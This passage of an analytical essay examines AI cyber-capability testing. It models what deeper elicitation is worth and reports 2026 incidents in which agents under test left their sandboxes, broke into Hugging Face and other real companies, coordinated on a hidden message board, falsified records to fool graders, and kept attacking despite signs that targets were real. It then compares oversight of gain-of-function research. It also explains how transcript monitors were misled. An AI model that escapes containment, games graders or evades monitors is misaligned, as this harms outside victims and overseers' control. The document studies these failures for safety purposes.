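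TechInformed reports that Moonshot went on to publish the weights. It isn't clear that the assessment should have stopped the release. The Last Ones is a weakly defended network, so completing it once in ten attempts would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold and might not meet High, which refers to reasonably well-defended targets. Neither AISI nor CAISI could have required Moonshot to wait. The assessment was useful to people outside the company, who learned that a freely available model could sometimes take over a weakly defended network.

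### What a test is worth

A simple model makes it possible to compare the benefit of a deeper test with the danger it adds. Suppose a lab will release a model without extra safeguards unless a test gives it a reason to add them. The model is dangerous with probability *p*, in which case misuse would cause a loss *L*. The test detects a dangerous model with probability *s*, its sensitivity. The lab then adds safeguards, which cost *C* and avert a share *r* of the loss, so each detection is worth *rL* − *C*. If the model is harmless, the test raises a false alarm with probability *f*, and the lab wastes *C*. The test itself has a probability *a* of causing an accident that does damage *D*. Altogether,

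Net value = *p* × *s* × (*r* × *L* − *C*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C* − *a* × *D*

As an invented example, let *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5, *L* = 1000, *C* = 50 and *f* = 0.1. Each detection is worth 0.5 × 1000 − 50 = 450, and false alarms reduce the value of testing by 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Before subtracting expected damage from accidents, a shallow test with a sensitivity of 0.4 is worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 450 − 4 = 32, and a deep test with a sensitivity of 0.9 is worth 77. Deeper elicitation therefore adds 45, so it is worthwhile only if it increases the expected damage from accidents, *a* × *D*, by less than 45. If an accident would do as much damage as the misuse, 1000, deeper testing is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of an accident by less than 4.5 percentage points.

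The value of the deeper test depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they averted only 10 percent of the loss instead of half, a detection would be worth 50 instead of 450, and the deeper test would add 5 instead of 45. If they averted 5 percent, the deeper test would add nothing. A lab whose safeguards are easy to defeat should therefore improve them, or be ready to withhold the model, before it attempts more ambitious elicitation.

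A deeper test could also produce more false alarms, for instance if testers credit the model with work done by a powerful scaffold. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the benefit of the deeper test would fall from 45 to 37.

People outside the lab bear most of *L* and much of *D*. A lab that counted only its own losses would get a different answer from one that counted everybody's, and it could test too little or too carelessly.

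### Presuming that every new model is dangerous

The formula compares testing with doing nothing, but a lab could also presume that every new frontier model is dangerous and add the safeguards without running the test. The strongest objection to elicitation is that a test result would then change nothing, and skipping the test would avoid the risk of an accident.

In the illustration, adding safeguards to every model costs 50 and halves an expected loss of 200, for a net value of 50.

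| Policy | Net value compared with no safeguards |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on every model, no test | 50 |
| Shallow test, safeguards only if it detects danger | 32 − *aD* |
| Deep test, safeguards only if it detects danger | 77 − *aD* |

The shallow test is worse than no test, even if it never causes an accident. With these numbers, safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10 percent. Passing the shallow test lowers that chance only from 20 percent to about 14 percent, so the lab should add the safeguards anyway. Passing the deep test lowers it to under 3 percent, and the lab can reasonably leave them off. An inability argument therefore gives the lab good reason to change its decision only if it rests on deep elicitation.

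Deep testing is better than presuming danger by 27, not 45, so the tolerable accident risk is lower than in the first calculation. The advantage shrinks further as danger becomes more likely. If half of all new models were dangerous, the two policies would have the same value even if the test carried no accident risk, and above that share presuming danger would be better.

OpenAI's models are probably well above the High threshold. The company has treated its leading models as High since February 2026, and it has rated Astra and its successor as Critical. Spending months to find out whether the next model is at least High would waste effort, so the objection is right in this case.

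Presuming danger works less well for deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The lab still has to decide how dangerous to presume the model is, because the measures for a Critical model go well beyond those for a High one. If it always presumed the worst, every model would carry the heaviest restrictions anyone could justify. The same formula applies to this decision, with *p* as the chance that a model already known to be High is also Critical and *C* as the cost of the additional safeguards.

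OpenAI's conduct in August supports both sides. It tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical ability, before later tests confirmed that presumption. But OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so it needed some evidence that Astra was different, and preliminary tests provided it. This suggests that a lab can often justify tighter controls with fairly modest elicitation. It needs the deepest elicitation to argue that those controls are unnecessary.

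Safeguards also burden defenders, who need the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and it warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Attackers who use an open-weight model avoid this friction. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders already can't use AI as freely as attackers can. A blanket presumption would widen that gap unless labs gave trusted defenders access quickly. If they did, the presumption would do less harm, and the case for testing would be somewhat weaker.

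Defenders also need warning. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which they can find and repair weaknesses before strong hacking ability becomes widely available. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells AI to defenders, but independent tests also support the idea of a delay. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. When AISI reported on The Last Ones in April, the second-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. In July, Kimi K3, which can be downloaded, averaged 17. Defenders who read the April results therefore had about three months' notice of what a downloadable model would be able to do.

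Presuming danger gives no such warning, because it doesn't show which attacks have become possible or how much they cost. The formula leaves out the benefit of this warning because it covers only what the lab does with its own model. The benefit depends on someone publishing the results, but a government institute could run the tests instead of the lab.

### How well scores predict harm

Another objection is that the scores are a poor guide to real-world harm, whoever produces them. Events in 2026 provide some evidence for this. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,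 warns cyber chief* (2026) that there was still no such rise in the exploitation of flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But these attacks had little in common with the abilities that define the Critical threshold. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who exploited familiar weaknesses, using widely available hacking frameworks together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that the tools gave the attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise have lacked.

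Kimi K3's results support the same conclusion. It took over a simulated company network, even though its failure to run code of its choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks might, on its own, have suggested a weak attacker. Against badly defended targets, persistence and low cost may matter more than the ability to build difficult exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI has so far made existing security gaps easier to exploit at scale but has not given attackers access where basic security is sound. Zero Energy is evidence that the most capable models can now go further than that in a laboratory, though the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks doesn't include any that did.

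This weakens the case for elicitation, but less than it might seem. The absence of attacks using Astra's best abilities doesn't prove that its scores were misleading, because OpenAI restricted access to those abilities in response to the scores. If the safeguards work, a dangerous model will appear as harmless as an overrated one. Cheap models also take time to gain an ability after the first model has it, and only a few months have passed since Astra's release.

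The objection is stronger against using scores to estimate the size of the loss. A hacking test can help estimate *p* in the formula, but it is of little use for estimating *L*, which depends on who the attackers are, what they want and how quickly their targets install patches. The Frontier Model Forum treats how to translate test performance into risk as an open question. Among the methods it lists, controlled trials come closest to answering it. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well the groups do at a security task. This measures how much the model adds to a human attacker's ability, which testing the model alone can't do. Such a trial would also have been better suited to this autumn's attacks, in which people used ordinary tools and known weaknesses and AI mostly saved them time and money.

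## When a hacking test reaches real systems

A hacking test can do more harm than good if the model attacks something outside the test, even when the results inform decisions about the model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, during testing. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems. By September, AISI, Meta and Google had acknowledged incidents of their own.

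### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model is given a known software flaw and must produce a working exploit. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the classifiers that block hacking. The models worked as agents, running commands and choosing their next steps without a human. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

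Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a second company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and a system run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. The Decoder reports that the agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. The damage could have spread much further, since many developers build on what they download from the site. But according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

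Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, triggered by agents attacking its research infrastructure rather than by the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, nine days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's systems, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same intrusion.

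Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The investigators had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The first signs appeared in ordinary training, before any hacking test. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task couldn't reach the files it needed and tried to break through to the internet. A few days later agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May some agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet use.

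On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on, and on 4 July their activity crashed the shared service. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

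OpenAI had evidence of unintended internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. Two weeks before the break-in, it also had evidence that a hacking test was attacking the company's own network. It patched the flaw it had found and started again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was, and it concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The blogger thezvi (2026) complains in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains little reflection on decision-making or safety culture. The complaint seems fair, because the report traces the agents' actions to the minute but doesn't explain why staff let the June run continue.

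### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's attempts. Some of these probably have no solution, because a flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker anything useful. The 198 tasks make up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

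OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. This complicates eliciting a model's full ability, since long runs and persistence are among the best ways to do it. When a task has no solution, they mostly give the model more time to look for a way around the task.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which they recognised was outside their task but thought would help the group. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. They did not submit these answers because they believed a grader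 would read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained this way. OpenAI had no such grader, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed their main reason for the attack.

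The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents falsified their own records. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, all small experiments intended to fool the automated grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The experiments did no harm in themselves, but investigators depend on these records after an accident.

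METR's findings have unusual limits. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they expect that it made errors they didn't catch. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says any important removals are noted in it. The agreed questions covered only the agents' behaviour, so METR did not examine the staff's decision on 27 June.

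### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin its review on 23 July. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four occurred in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

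| Model | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (one run) | Another organisation's machine, where it gained administrator access and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target; it took credentials and user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | In the most aggressive run, it lost access |
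| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that installed a malicious software package it had published; one of them exposed credentials to a security company's live database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model (one run) | One company's internet-facing application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The incidents went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not detected anything. The fourth took place in January and came to light in August, when staff collecting transcripts for METR realised that their first search had missed a batch. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training and found nothing else as serious.

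The malicious package did little damage, partly by luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for safety. The public registry removed the package within an hour, but an ordinary developer who installed it before then would not have had the protection of isolation.

### Six runs in 141,006

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The chance that a model with internet access attacks somebody could be higher, because the 141,006 are runs in which Claude "could have" obtained access, and Anthropic does not say how many had an open connection. If, hypothetically, only 600 did, the rate among those runs would be 1 percent.

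The count of six also has problems. Four of the runs repeated one task against one company, so they are closer to a single accident than to four. The reviewed set did not include the January incident. Anthropic also counted only successful intrusions, although a model that tried to break in and failed was just as badly contained. Siddik (2026) argues in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of how testers contain such models, that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures do not establish a common technical cause or a rate of recurrence.

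A test by AISI comes closer to measuring exposed runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do in realistic conditions. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that in 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI saw signs of possible deception and had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

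AISI's ten runs in 122 come to about 8 percent, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's fraction. The two figures measure different things because AISI included failed attempts, and most of the actions it counted came from one model on two tasks. Still, the gap suggests that Anthropic's figure is low mostly because its models rarely had both an open connection and a reason to use it.

AISI's incident lasted from 25 to 28 July, beginning four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI is a government body with no product to sell or release date to meet. Commercial pressure therefore can't fully explain these accidents, and moving the tests from labs to a government body would not by itself prevent them.

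Less is public about the other cases. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real systems.

### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and in an alignment failure the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. Anthropic argued that the prompts had told Claude there was no internet access, so it had some reason to think the real systems were part of the exercise. The company was also encouraged that the most recent of the three models had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company.

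Anthropic withdrew this reading in September. That reading had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and further experiments with Mythos 5 made those statements hard to accept. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of them to be evidence of real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1 percent that way during the run. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to write that its target might be real, but it took the same actions about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

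Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could do harm. The research model did stop, but when researchers replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

The experiments support part of the July reading too. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but acted on the assumption that the company had agreed to take part. It acted against the company in 69 percent of replays. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. A reminder of the scope stopped it immediately in 90 percent of replays when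 the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence about scope at the top of the prompt is weak protection.

One cause was a training decision unrelated to the tests. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse.

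Commentators on the OpenAI case disagree in similar ways. SANS Internet Storm Center calls it a classic containment failure and warns that a company's story about its dangerously capable model is also good marketing. METR has since read the transcripts and corroborated much of the story. According to thezvi, METR's findings show the danger that people worried about AI had predicted all along.

Both explanations can be true, because outsiders are harmed only if the network is open and the model attacks what it finds there. The dispute still matters in practice. A lab that blamed only the configuration could correct the settings and carry on, and the model would attack someone else the next time a setting was wrong.

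### Did the tests cause the harm or reveal it?

Critics of elicitation can argue that the tests created the danger. The labs removed the safeguards, told the models to attack, gave them impossible tasks and left them running for hours or days. Customers' models run under different conditions. When Anthropic ran the hacking classifiers from its released models on the first three incidents, it found that the classifiers would have blocked each one almost immediately after processing the instructions.

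OpenAI has a similar result. After the break-in, it built a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce this behaviour more than a hundredfold compared with the short, generic prompts it uses for research models. This is strong evidence that the set-up mattered, but it is less reassuring about products, which run at a much larger scale. If one run in ten misbehaved in the test, a hundredfold reduction would still leave a thousand incidents in every million equally frustrating sessions. The result is also no evidence of how the model would behave if a thief ran it without OpenAI's instructions.

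The opposing argument is that the tests exposed a fault that would have appeared eventually. The events of May support this, since the agents that first tried to get onto the internet were doing training tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic found the same tendency in simulated programming and data work. When a task could not be finished inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs. Some outside organisations already use Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, so their deployment is much like the test. Safeguards built for other purposes may not help. Anthropic's coding product has a feature that blocks risky actions, but it would have stopped only 7 percent of what the internal research model did.

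This second argument is right about the models, but it doesn't excuse the accidents, because the labs could have found the fault without real victims. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that couldn't be solved within its scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, and nobody outside was affected. Anthropic admits it had never before tested a hacking exercise that combined mixed signals about what was real with no permitted solution. It could have run such a test before July.

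In a simulation, it is hard to tell a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody can be hurt from a more dangerous one that would do the same to real people. In every harmful simulated run, the model had written that something about its situation was fake, and it was correct. The real incidents provided evidence on this question that a sealed test could not have. The transcripts are therefore worth studying closely, but getting more such evidence would be a poor reason to take the same risk again.

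### What the labs changed

OpenAI cut its research systems off from most of the internet. Under the plan in its August report, high-risk tests can access, at most, stored copies of web pages. The tests run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single failure should not let a model out. Monitors read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was also developing tools that could halt a whole category of tests, or end a run automatically if nobody answered the alert.

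Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar measures. The company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic acknowledges that a large security effort earlier in the year overlooked tests, especially those that other organisations ran. Before the incidents, it usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the runs had finished.

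It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each test.
- Before the real runs begin, the model tries to escape the sandbox under close supervision, so that the tester can repair any weaknesses.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
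- The prompt sets out what is in scope, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the run live and ends it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Anthropic has since resumed both kinds of testing.

### Whether the changes are enough

Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from the labs, which tested them against incidents they already understood. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert did reach staff in June and they let the run continue. The requirement to pause a run unless staff can rule out a problem addresses this failure more directly than better detection does. It will be hardest to follow when most alerts are false and each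 pause delays a release.

Anthropic reports that its live classifier reliably catches the behaviour seen in its incidents. Another of its new monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from this monitor, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. But for the internal research model, the same monitor worked only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. A lab therefore needs to run monitors both with and without access to the model's reasoning.

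The models have also improved, though not enough for a lab to relax its containment. In the simulated capture-the-flag task, Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The rates outside the simulation may be lower, since Anthropic designed it to provoke bad behaviour.

There is little independent evidence on whether the companies' fixes work. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's remedies. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it at least eight weeks and wide access to transcripts and staff, but covers the four incidents and does not test the new controls. Testers also still misconfigure their tests, as AISI did in the later Zero Energy test. That range had no internet connection, so one wrong setting did not give the models access to anyone else's systems.

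Isolating a test from the internet makes it less realistic and can lower the score, though stored web pages restore some realism. For tests that need a live connection, Anthropic says it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the test's scope. If they can't, it is better to accept a somewhat low score than to run the test on other people's systems.

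The requirement that every task have a solution is harder to meet. It would remove many of the tasks that caused problems in ExploitGym, but the most informative tests are often those that no one knows how to solve. A search for zero-days, for example, may find nothing because none exist. Giving the model a working way to quit may be more useful for such tests. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task before it attacked anyone, but the command was broken, and it tried seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to end the task without penalty, the model quit every time, within four turns of finding that its target had gone. A model that can quit may also do so too early and appear less capable than it is, so testers would have to check how often it gives up on tasks it can do.

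## What the oversight of gain-of-function research teaches

Virologists have argued since 2011 about whether to make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly in order to learn how a pandemic might start. These experiments are a small part of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced ability and is mostly harmless. Critics can object that the disputed experiments expose outsiders to one risk so that researchers can learn about another, and they can make the same objection to hacking tests. The US government has rewritten its rules for the pathogen work several times, so there is a record to learn from.

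### The ferret experiments

By late 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. By then two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, to review the two papers before publication. The board had no power to block them. It first advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, the board voted for full publication of both, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other.

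By then the viruses existed, so the board could argue only about the text. Flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Meanwhile, the government began writing rules that applied before an experiment started, when it could still refuse funding.

### From a pause to a ban

Accidents at the government's own laboratories led to the next change. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that staff had mistaken live anthrax bacteria for dead ones and shipped them, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved enhanced pathogens, but in October the White House paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's infectious disease institute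 sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to CRS's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for Congress.

In January 2017 the White House told departments how to review such projects, and each department could end its pause on funding once it had a review procedure. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, ever wrote one.

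A broader policy followed in May 2024. It removed exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work, but it dropped the requirement that Epstein considers most important, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. This principle allows researchers to build a dangerous pathogen only if it is a credible source of a future pandemic. Otherwise the experiment protects people against a disease that would probably never have existed without it.

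The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded work of this kind and called for a new policy. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The earlier policies allowed the most dangerous work after a special review, whereas the new one forbids it and uses review to confirm that borderline projects don't qualify as dangerous. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review board.

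The American Society for Microbiology objected at once, saying that the categories were so broad that ending the work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some advocates of tighter rules were uneasy too. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for them since 2014, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

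### How a review worked

Suppose a virologist had applied to NIH in 2018 for money to make another bird flu spread between mammals. Under the HHS framework of December 2017, her proposal would have gone through four steps:

1. She submits it to NIH, where expert reviewers judge whether the science is sound.
2. NIH decides whether she can be "reasonably anticipated" to create, use or transfer an enhanced pathogen that is likely to be both highly virulent and capable of uncontrollable spread among humans. If the answer is no, the special review ends here.
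3. If the answer is yes, a multidisciplinary group at HHS, outside NIH, examines the proposal against eight criteria.
4. HHS approves or refuses. A refusal prevents NIH from funding the project, while an approval allows NIH to fund it but doesn't oblige it to.

The criteria required, among other things, that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, that the potential benefits justify the risks, and that no safer method could answer the question equally well. The virologist and her institution also had to show they could work safely and respond to an accident. The White House guidance had required departments to establish that a project met every criterion, but HHS wrote that its reviewers would "consider" the criteria, which seemed to let strength on one make up for weakness on another.

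Under the 2026 policy, she must also state in writing whether her work might be dangerous. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at her own institution helps her write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the experiment out of the prohibited categories. A single independent board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the agency. If she conceals or fails to recognise dangerous work, she can lose her federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funds for up to five years.

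### Four reviews in seven years

HHS could refuse projects under the 2017 framework, and once did, but it reviewed only four. It approved two in 2018, with changes to reduce the risk. It let a third, submitted in 2019, go ahead without enhanced pathogens, and it refused the fourth in 2024.

Epstein contrasts this with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the work never reached HHS, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

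The weak point was the second step, in which the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else would review it. NIH's most disputed decision at this step was that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied to work it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That work combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the results in mice with a human receptor. Epstein thinks the wording of these rules left so much to judgement that NIH was within its rights. NIH says the viruses in the project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it.

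Outsiders had few ways to check such decisions. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) asked the government to open up the review process, publish reviews before the work began, and have senior officials sign off on approvals. The advisory board also called for more transparency in 2023. The 2026 policy goes some way towards this by requiring the new board to report its recommendations every year and allowing it to audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous. Those audits directly address the second step, and they would be just as useful for AI tests, because a lab that decides for itself which tests are risky enough to need outside review could have a clean record simply by never referring any.

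### Two estimates of the same risk

The most detailed public argument about accidents began with *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, by Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014). They calculated the expected deaths from a year's work on a deadly, transmissible flu in one laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment.

They started with US records that showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent a year. Simple models put the chance that one infected worker starts a global spread at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying these gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion, and the researchers assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. The result was an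 expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a very few in which millions die. (The paper prints 2 million as the lowest death toll of such a pandemic, but its inputs give about 17 million, which is also what the figure of 2,000 requires.)

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier replied with a calculation for his own Rotterdam laboratory, where ten people had access. He concluded that an infection that spread to anyone else would occur less than once in 33 billion years. He also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic, but offered no figure of his own. Even with Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest toll, his probability gives an expected 0.05 deaths a year.

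The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table divides the gap into Fouchier's successive adjustments and gives the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and he counts per worker | 14 | Laboratories abroad have had viral infections, and many go unreported |
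| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The original rate already includes vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The original rate already includes treatment |
| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | There are no data, and someone must notice the infection first |
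| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | This undermines the reason for using ferrets |

The disagreement is only partly about the accident records. Two round factors of 100 together account for a 10,000-fold difference between the estimates. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is also weaker evidence than it sounds. By a standard statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15 percent per laboratory-year (3 divided by 2,044), which is close to their original figure.

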